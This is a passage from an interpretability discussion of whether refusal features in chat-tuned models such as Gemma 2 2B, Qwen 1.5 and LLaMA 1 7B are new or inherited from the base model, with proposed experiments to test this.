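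The specific parts could also have existed in the base model. As noted earlier, many chat-specific latents are active on the control tokens of the dialogue format, so s might be a base feature for weapons or stereotypes that chat-tuning moved to a new position. The two teams also studied different models, with the crosscoder comparing versions of Gemma 2 2B. To test this, researchers could compute the refusal direction for Gemma 2 2B, remove it from the refusal latents' decoder vectors, and look for what remains in the base model's activations on the words of the request.

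Whether a feature counts as new also depends on the base model's pretraining data. In the online discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, a reader pointed out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 was trained on unfiltered web text. If their pretraining data included chatbot answers, they could have learned to refuse from those. A base model may also be predicting how a character would reply. Another commenter suggested that the model would predict that an assistant would refuse and that a henchman would have fewer scruples.

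LLaMA 1 7B is a cleaner case because its pretraining data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In it, Kissane and colleagues found evidence against the idea that chat-tuning only reinforces an existing mechanism. The same kind of chat-tuning may therefore create a refusal feature in one model and strengthen an existing one in another. Researchers could test this by pretraining two small models, only one of them on text that includes assistant dialogues, then giving both the same chat-tuning and measuring refusal before and after.
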